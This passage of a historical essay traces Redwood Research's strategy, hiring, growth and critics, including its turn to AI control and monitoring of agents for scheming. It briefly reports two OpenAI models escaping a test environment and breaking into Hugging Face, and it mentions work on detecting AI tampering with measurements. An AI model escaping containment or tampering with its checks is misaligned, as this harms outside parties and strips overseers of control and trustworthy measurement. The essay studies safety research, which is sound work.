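Shlegeris's expectations of the companies fell. *Ten people on the inside*, his January 2025 essay, describes a company that claims to care about AI risk but has only ten employees who are really concerned about catastrophe from misalignment. He found it "scarily plausible" that a leading developer would look like this. The ten have little political capital, and all they can do is make it easier for the company to let them carry on than to fire them. Their safety measures can use only a little of the company's computing power, perhaps 3%, and must hardly inconvenience other staff, because the company will drop any measure that makes their work harder.

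This is the 2021 model with almost all the pressure removed, and it favours different research. In 2021 Shlegeris wanted to smooth out complicated schemes. Four years later he wanted techniques whose complexity only one small team would have to handle, and he wanted outsiders to do research that the ten could import.

Even this struck some readers as optimistic. Ten people out of roughly 1,000 researchers would get about 1% of the computing power if it were divided by headcount. One defender of the 3% figure argued that the ten could get more because the company would want some of their projects anyway, such as monitoring how its own staff use its models. A critic with experience at Google put the share nearer 0.3%, because he expected the company to value their work less than that of other researchers. He thought they could still do useful work with that much, and objected more strongly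 to the idea that measures could bother nobody. In a large company, he argued, practically every useful change makes somebody's job harder, though monitoring that reviews what AI systems have done after the fact might be an exception. If he is right, outside research cannot remove all the inconvenience, and some pressure will always be necessary.

In the podcast, Shlegeris and Greenblatt describe the same loss of confidence. In mid-2023 Shlegeris thought it plausible that companies would set a yearly limit on the risk of an AI takeover and try to stay below it. By 2025 he thought this much less likely, and he also thought companies were less able to do complicated things than one might naively expect. That was part of the appeal of AI control, Redwood's later research programme, which looks for ways to keep AI systems from doing serious harm even if they are trying to. Companies can add many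 control measures to a system without changing how they train it.

This programme kept part of the yearly rehearsal. Shlegeris suggested that companies set up a team now to search live records of their AI agents' activity and investigate anything odd, even though he saw no real need for this yet as a defence against scheming. The team would get access and practice early, and could later start looking for misaligned behaviour without inconveniencing anyone else.

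The history of classifiers fits the original plan poorly. AI companies did adopt adversarially tested output filters, as Redwood might have hoped, but not because Redwood had made it easier. Shlegeris asked Ethan Perez of Anthropic whether Redwood's paper had helped with the constitutional classifiers and learned that it hadn't had much influence. Redwood's tool for suggesting word changes to attackers may have been more sophisticated than what Anthropic used, but Greenblatt had the impression that Anthropic's simpler methods had worked well enough and that its staff were short of time. A company under real pressure to solve a problem can work out many of the practical details itself.

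Employees and governments both pressured the companies in the summer of 2026. In July, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need, but did not ask any company to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter as companies, according to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

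Two of Shlegeris's five sources, employees and leaders, were therefore pushing for the same thing, but no company acted alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the reason in its title: a lab that slows down by itself loses ground to the others. In Shlegeris's terms, slowing down is not competitive. The signatories wanted pressure on every lab at once, which he had thought might work where pressure on one would not. In 2021 he had been more hopeful about regulation and voluntary agreements between labs than about public pressure. He cited OpenAI's promise that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it.

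The US government had already shown it could impose a delay. Earlier that summer, Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI postpone the full release of GPT-5.6. Nolan describes a process with few rules and little transparency. Such pressure affects when a company may release a model, but it gives the company no particular reason to adopt a better alignment technique unless officials make the release depend on one.

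### The forecasts for five to ten years

On 7 October 2021, Shlegeris listed changes in alignment research that he considered fairly likely over the next five to ten years. He thought there might be a lot of theoretical progress, which would give applied researchers specific training schemes to implement and theorists narrow, well-defined problems to work on in parallel. He expected a better sense of which practical research is useful. He also expected to become noticeably more optimistic or more pessimistic, depending on whether a plan appeared that seemed sound to him.

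In the podcast, Shlegeris recalled a "glorious, optimistic time" around the start of 2022 when he and his colleagues thought ARC might within months lead them to a good solution for both giving a system the right objective and making sure it really adopts that objective. This did not happen, and Redwood had fewer theoretical schemes to make practical than its plan required.

Redwood changed its mind about which practical research is useful, mostly by rethinking what it was preparing for. It had begun by looking for methods that would work on vastly superhuman systems, which by 2025 Shlegeris considered to some extent a mistake. He now concentrated on systems powerful enough to automate AI research but not much more powerful, because he thought things could still turn out well or badly from there. In late 2023 he had felt for the first time that he understood a safety plan from end to end.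 The plan relied heavily on control, so it was a way to get through a period with systems that might be untrustworthy, not the general solution he had been waiting for.

His forecast that companies would want to draw out the knowledge in their models has held up better. They have since made training on human feedback a routine part of building chatbots. But some of the best-known work on the harder version of the problem still came from alignment researchers. In 2023 a team at OpenAI studied "weak-to-strong generalization", or whether a weak model's imperfect labels can bring out the abilities of a stronger one. Redwood had published similar work on detecting when an AI has tampered with the measurements people use to check it. Shlegeris estimated that OpenAI's paper, which used simpler methods and test cases, got about a thousand times as much attention.

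## Hiring, organisation and relations with other alignment groups

In the AMA, Thomas said Redwood planned to ask researchers across the field for project ideas, hire researchers and engineers to work on them, and provide management and operational support. Each idea needed a convincing explanation of how it solved part of the problem of aligning superintelligent systems, or at least closely resembled part of it.

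The plan rested on Thomas's suspicion that an organisation has to concentrate on alignment to produce a lot of good alignment research. He cited the startup investor Paul Graham's advice that focus matters most. But he also said that researchers who lose touch with the best people in machine learning may do worse work, even if those people don't care about alignment, and that alignment work may need the latest technology, which an organisation might have to develop itself. He therefore thought the industry labs were a reasonable bet too, with less variable results than groups like Redwood but a smaller chance of outstanding ones.

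Buck Shlegeris expected three bottlenecks over the next five years. It would be hard to hire people who could lead and carry out machine-learning projects and reason about which applied problems to attack. Theory might be too undeveloped to supply compelling projects. And Redwood might stop functioning well as it grew. Thomas also listed a shortage of tractable projects among the field's problems, but he doubted that this was because existing models were too weak. He guessed that researchers had done less than half of the alignment work possible with 2021 models, and he could imagine ten or more remaining projects as helpful as *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback*. If he was right, the difficulty was largely in identifying those projects.

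### People and pay

One reader asked whether Redwood needed leaders with a strong record in machine learning, either to do the most useful research or to get the field to take it seriously. Shlegeris thought that the projects he wanted to do, like the summarization project, did not depend much on top researchers. These projects needed people who could improve a network's performance on a classification task, reason about the analogy with AGI, and decide what feedback to give labellers. He conceded that some other kinds of research would be hard for Redwood. He was not worried about its reputation, because in his experience machine-learning researchers usually judge work on its merits.

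Shlegeris said the staff with the most relevant experience were probably Daniel Ziegler, who had worked on GPT-3 and several alignment projects at OpenAI, and Peter Schmidt-Nielsen. The team most often sought advice from Christiano and from Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy.

Software engineers with no background in machine learning could more easily join Redwood in infrastructure roles. Redwood wanted people who could build web systems quickly and well, and some applicants had learned enough from hobby projects. Shlegeris advised the others to get practice in a job, for example as a general backend engineer at a startup, preferably one that used machine learning. He also advised them to take on more responsibility when they could, and to practise working out what a business needs and how to deliver it.

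Redwood usually paid its staff entirely in salary because, as a nonprofit, it had no shares to give. Shlegeris thought almost all the talent was outside effective altruism and wanted to pay enough to attract it, but Redwood had not settled its pay policy. Outside critics later estimated that a junior or mid-level research engineer at Redwood earned $150,000 to $250,000, compared with $200,000 to $500,000 for similar work at a for-profit lab.

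When another reader asked what would help someone start a similar organisation, Shlegeris listed administrative competence, the ability to lead relevant research, a way to get a team, and contacts in effective altruism. He had spent several years on outreach for MIRI, so he knew many people who might join Redwood or advise it. He suggested that would-be competitors first work on an alignment team, preferably as its leader. He said Redwood would be happy to have them, though it would encourage them to consider running their research inside Redwood instead of leaving.

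### Theorists, companies and universities

Redwood left most theory to others. Thomas hoped that groups such as Christiano's ARC would produce more concrete schemes for aligning superhuman AI, which would make it easier to define engineering projects that test parts of them. Redwood also ran a shared office called Constellation, where people from ARC, MIRI and Open Philanthropy often worked, according to *Redwood Research is hiring for several roles*, an early job notice.

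Anthropic competed with Redwood for recruits but also showed Redwood its own unpublished work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Redwood made interpretability its second main line of research in late 2021.

A reader asked whether alignment should become a standard academic subject, perhaps through problems and metrics that suit academic journals. Shlegeris thought it would be good to get more useful work out of universities and considered three ways to do it.

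The most ambitious approach was to get academia to care about existential risk for its own sake and understand the problem well enough that its quality control would reward useful work. Shlegeris was "pretty pessimistic" about this. Almost everyone whose thinking about alignment excited him had spent a very long time considering AI risk and talking about it with others.

Funders could instead get academics who don't share their motive to solve particular problems. Shlegeris said effective altruist funders had often tried this and found it difficult, though he liked some academic work on interpretability and adversarial robustness. By comparison, he said, if Google needed help from an academic field, it would probably do better to hire a few researchers or make specific grants than to try to interest the whole field in its problem.

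He was more hopeful about getting academics to think well of alignment research, even if they did none themselves. University researchers who worried about existential risk would then have more freedom to work on it.

### From a hundred people to a thousand

A reader asked what it would take for the field to employ a thousand researchers and engineers, and Thomas's operating plan was part of his answer. He guessed that about 100 people were then doing alignment research motivated by existential risk, and sketched a good and achievable way to distribute a thousand.

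| Where they work | Thomas's guess for 2021 | His split of a future thousand |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alignment organisations | 30 | 500 |
| Industry labs | 30 | 300 |
| Academia | 30 | 100 |
| Independent | 10 | 50 |
| Government | 0 | 50 |

These very rough figures have alignment organisations growing about seventeenfold and academia only about threefold, which shows how much he expected from organisations like his own. Thomas thought alignment organisations might be much more willing and able to absorb new people productively.

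Shlegeris guessed that another 30 to 100 people would start alignment research if the right institutions existed. Hiring all of them would at most double the field. Further growth would require more people to become concerned about AI risk, and he was pleased that Open Philanthropy and student groups were working on this. He did not know what share of an alignment organisation's technical staff needed to understand and care about existential risk, and could imagine it being 10% or 90%. The share matters a lot for recruitment, because at 10% an organisation can hire mostly ordinary engineers.

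Thomas warned that headcount is a poor measure of a field's output. In the later podcast, Shlegeris and Greenblatt complained that many people interested in AI safety still lacked basic concepts, such as the difference between preventing a model from becoming misaligned and limiting the harm that a misaligned model can do. Shlegeris estimated that "a couple dozen" people could discuss such matters properly.

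In December 2021 Redwood brought about 40 people to Berkeley for a three-week course, the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp. Shlegeris modelled it on a programming bootcamp he attended at 19, where he found that learners progress much faster when someone nearby can get them unstuck. The course was mainly meant to help people who already wanted to work on AI safety get jobs and do them better. Shlegeris later thought that perhaps a majority of the participants had gone into the field, though many would have done so anyway.

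### How Redwood might fail

A reader imagined that Redwood had wasted hundreds of researcher-years by 2027. Shlegeris replied that Redwood would probably fail before it had used a hundred, so he also considered ways it could waste 30.

Redwood might do research badly because it organised projects poorly, never built good infrastructure or could not hire a kind of person it needed. It might do research well but still fail at its projects, which Shlegeris would count against it mainly if the reason could have been known in advance. Or the projects might succeed but be useless because Redwood had misunderstood the alignment problem.

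None of these would be enough to make Redwood a complete failure, because part of its value lay in training people and building the capacity for better research later, including at other organisations that hired its staff away.

Poor execution was a large part of the trouble. The injury classifier fell well short of its target, and Shlegeris later wished that Redwood had assumed its first paper would go badly and started with a month-long project. Greenblatt attributed many of the interpretability mistakes to "just generically not being very good researchers", by which he meant poor judgement about how to start a project and when to give up. Both also came to think that Redwood had chosen the wrong research. Shlegeris said that it should basically not have done interpretability at all, and should have thought harder about how AI would develop.

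Redwood's capacity building went better. By early 2023, its training programmes were the largest source of recruits for ARC's model-testing group, having supplied three employees and two people on trial.

### Growth and contraction

Redwood Research published the podcast on 4 January 2026, about five months after recording it. In it, Shlegeris said that Redwood had planned in 2021 to double its technical staff every six months, a strategy he called "foolish". At that rate, Redwood would have grown from six people in mid-2021 to 96 by mid-2023, about as many as Thomas thought worked in the whole field when he answered the AMA.

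The plan had seemed natural at the time because money for AI safety was plentiful, effective altruism was becoming better known, and talented people wanted to join. Redwood also expected to become better than others at managing large amounts of alignment research fairly quickly. It completed the first doubling by January 2022 and nearly completed the second by the middle of that year, when it had about 20 people, many of them interns or part-timers.

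Redwood then shrank as temporary staff finished their terms. Others left after Redwood lost confidence in interpretability in late 2022, some by choice and some because Shlegeris doubted that they would work out. Everyone on the adversarial training project also eventually left. By late 2023 Redwood had four full-time staff and had turned to AI control. Redwood says that AI companies and other researchers have since built on its work in that area.

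Shlegeris and Greenblatt then seriously considered closing Redwood and joining AI companies to put their ideas into practice there. When employees asked how secure their jobs were, the answer was "Not at all." Redwood hired less actively during this time, and people were less keen to join. Another researcher left for Anthropic, leaving only Shlegeris and Greenblatt on the research team. They decided to keep Redwood going, and when they recorded the podcast it had 12 full-time employees, one of whom mostly pursued separate work, and a larger number of interns and fellows.

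Shlegeris's main lesson was that an organisation should work out what it wants to do and be good at before it hires many people. Redwood had gone into interpretability partly because he thought he was good at inventing mathematical concepts, but this turned out not to be the most useful skill for the work. He came to think Redwood should have built on his interest in how AI will develop and in working backwards from there to useful research.

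But Shlegeris also thought that a larger Redwood would have worked far better with two more hires. Redwood had held fairly serious talks with Ethan Perez, who went to Anthropic, and Rohin Shah, who stayed at Google DeepMind. Shlegeris believed that Perez would have pushed for quicker, smaller projects. Greenblatt was less sure, since Perez knew less in 2022 than he does now.

Redwood's later experience also supports keeping teams small. Two or three people finished one of its most successful papers in about four months. The sequel took 16 or 17 months. People joined and left during the project, and sometimes only one person worked on it full time. Shlegeris blamed divided attention, inexperience and a test environment that he should have fixed sooner. Greenblatt thought the turnover itself had added a lot of time.

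### The critique of 2023

In March 2023, while Redwood was shrinking, a group of anonymous critics posted a long assessment of it on the EA Forum after showing Redwood a draft. They counted just over $21 million in funding and about ten departures. They thought the research had some value but was underwhelming for the money, and they judged Redwood's best paper no more impressive than the best work of a few independent researchers and PhD students.

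Critics compared Redwood with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which received about $3 million a year. They wrote that Redwood had 3.5 times the funding without 3.5 times the output. Thomas objected to using the full total elsewhere in the discussion, because about a third of it paid for Constellation. If the remaining $14 million covered two years, Redwood received about 2.3 times as much as the Berkeley centre. The critics acknowledged that the two had similar numbers of people working on alignment, so Redwood compares better by headcount than by budget.

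They also thought that Redwood's closeness to Open Philanthropy might have weakened the foundation's scrutiny. Karnofsky had a role in both organisations, foundation staff worked in Redwood's office, and people at the two organisations had personal relationships with each other. One reader replied that funders often take board seats and that this is responsible. Another doubted that the foundation would have given the money to other alignment groups, since it was shorter of time to assess grants than of funds. A third pointed out that Redwood had also used some of that time.

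The critics' complaint about senior staff contradicted what Shlegeris had said in the AMA. They argued that Redwood had made avoidable mistakes because it lacked experienced machine-learning researchers. One example was an adversarial training project whose failure, they said, was predictable after nearly a decade of similar attempts by others. An academic who had advised Redwood answered that one could say this of any ambitious project that fails. He thought the problem was well chosen and blamed the execution. After the paper, he said, the team spent several months on simpler versions of the task without enough progress, and it should have stopped sooner. It lost some of that time because it didn't know the literature well enough.

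Thomas replied that the team had reviewed the literature and consulted experts at the start, and that he had fooled a comparable model from Meta by hand in about ten minutes but needed Redwood's special tools to fool its classifier. His test was informal, he had an interest in the result, and it was not relevant to the criticism about knowing when to stop. Shlegeris's later regret about Perez and Shah suggests that the critics were at least partly right about senior researchers. They were probably less right to treat a doctorate as the standard. The academic adviser considered Shlegeris a stronger researcher than most people with doctorates in machine learning, though weaker at experiments, and some of the critics raised their opinion of him in response.

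The most serious allegations were about how Redwood treated its staff. The critics had heard of burnout, trial periods of up to four months, and people being dismissed after setbacks in their lives made them temporarily less productive. They believed that Redwood's leaders did not prioritise work culture or diversity, which Redwood denied. One anonymous commenter described an awful experience there for similar reasons, and the forum's moderators reminded readers that the account was uncorroborated. A woman who worked at Constellation wrote that she felt very comfortable there. Because so much of the evidence is anonymous or second-hand, an outsider can't tell how common the bad experiences were.

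In his main reply, Thomas said he shared many of the concerns and called scaling up too quickly Redwood's most important error so far. It had strained inexperienced managers and contributed to some people having an unexpectedly bad time. Karnofsky and Cotra, both from Open Philanthropy, had warned him about it more than once, which complicates the complaint about the foundation. Redwood had kept growing because Thomas feared that waiting for a very clear research direction would slow its learning and deny people the chance to contribute. He now thought he had been wrong.

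Thomas only partly agreed with the assessment. He thought Redwood's most significant output was causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of what a neural network is doing, and he was moderately optimistic about the future. But he also wanted the team to be more stable and to produce research faster.

### Leadership and recruitment since then

Thomas was Redwood's chief executive for two years. According to Redwood's profile *Nate Thomas*, he then became board chair and the chief executive of Constellation, now an AI safety research centre. Shlegeris succeeded him at Redwood, whose profile *Buck Shlegeris* lists him as chief executive. Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist, according to *Ryan Greenblatt*, a profile by Forethought, a research organisation on whose board he sits.

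In the podcast, Shlegeris said the big question about growth was whether capable people should leave AI companies to join Redwood. He mainly had Anthropic in mind, because it already employed many safety researchers. He was not confident enough in the benefits of moving to make the case to the people he most wanted to hire. Greenblatt wondered whether they were being too scrupulous, since most chief executives pitch jobs with far more confidence than the facts justify.
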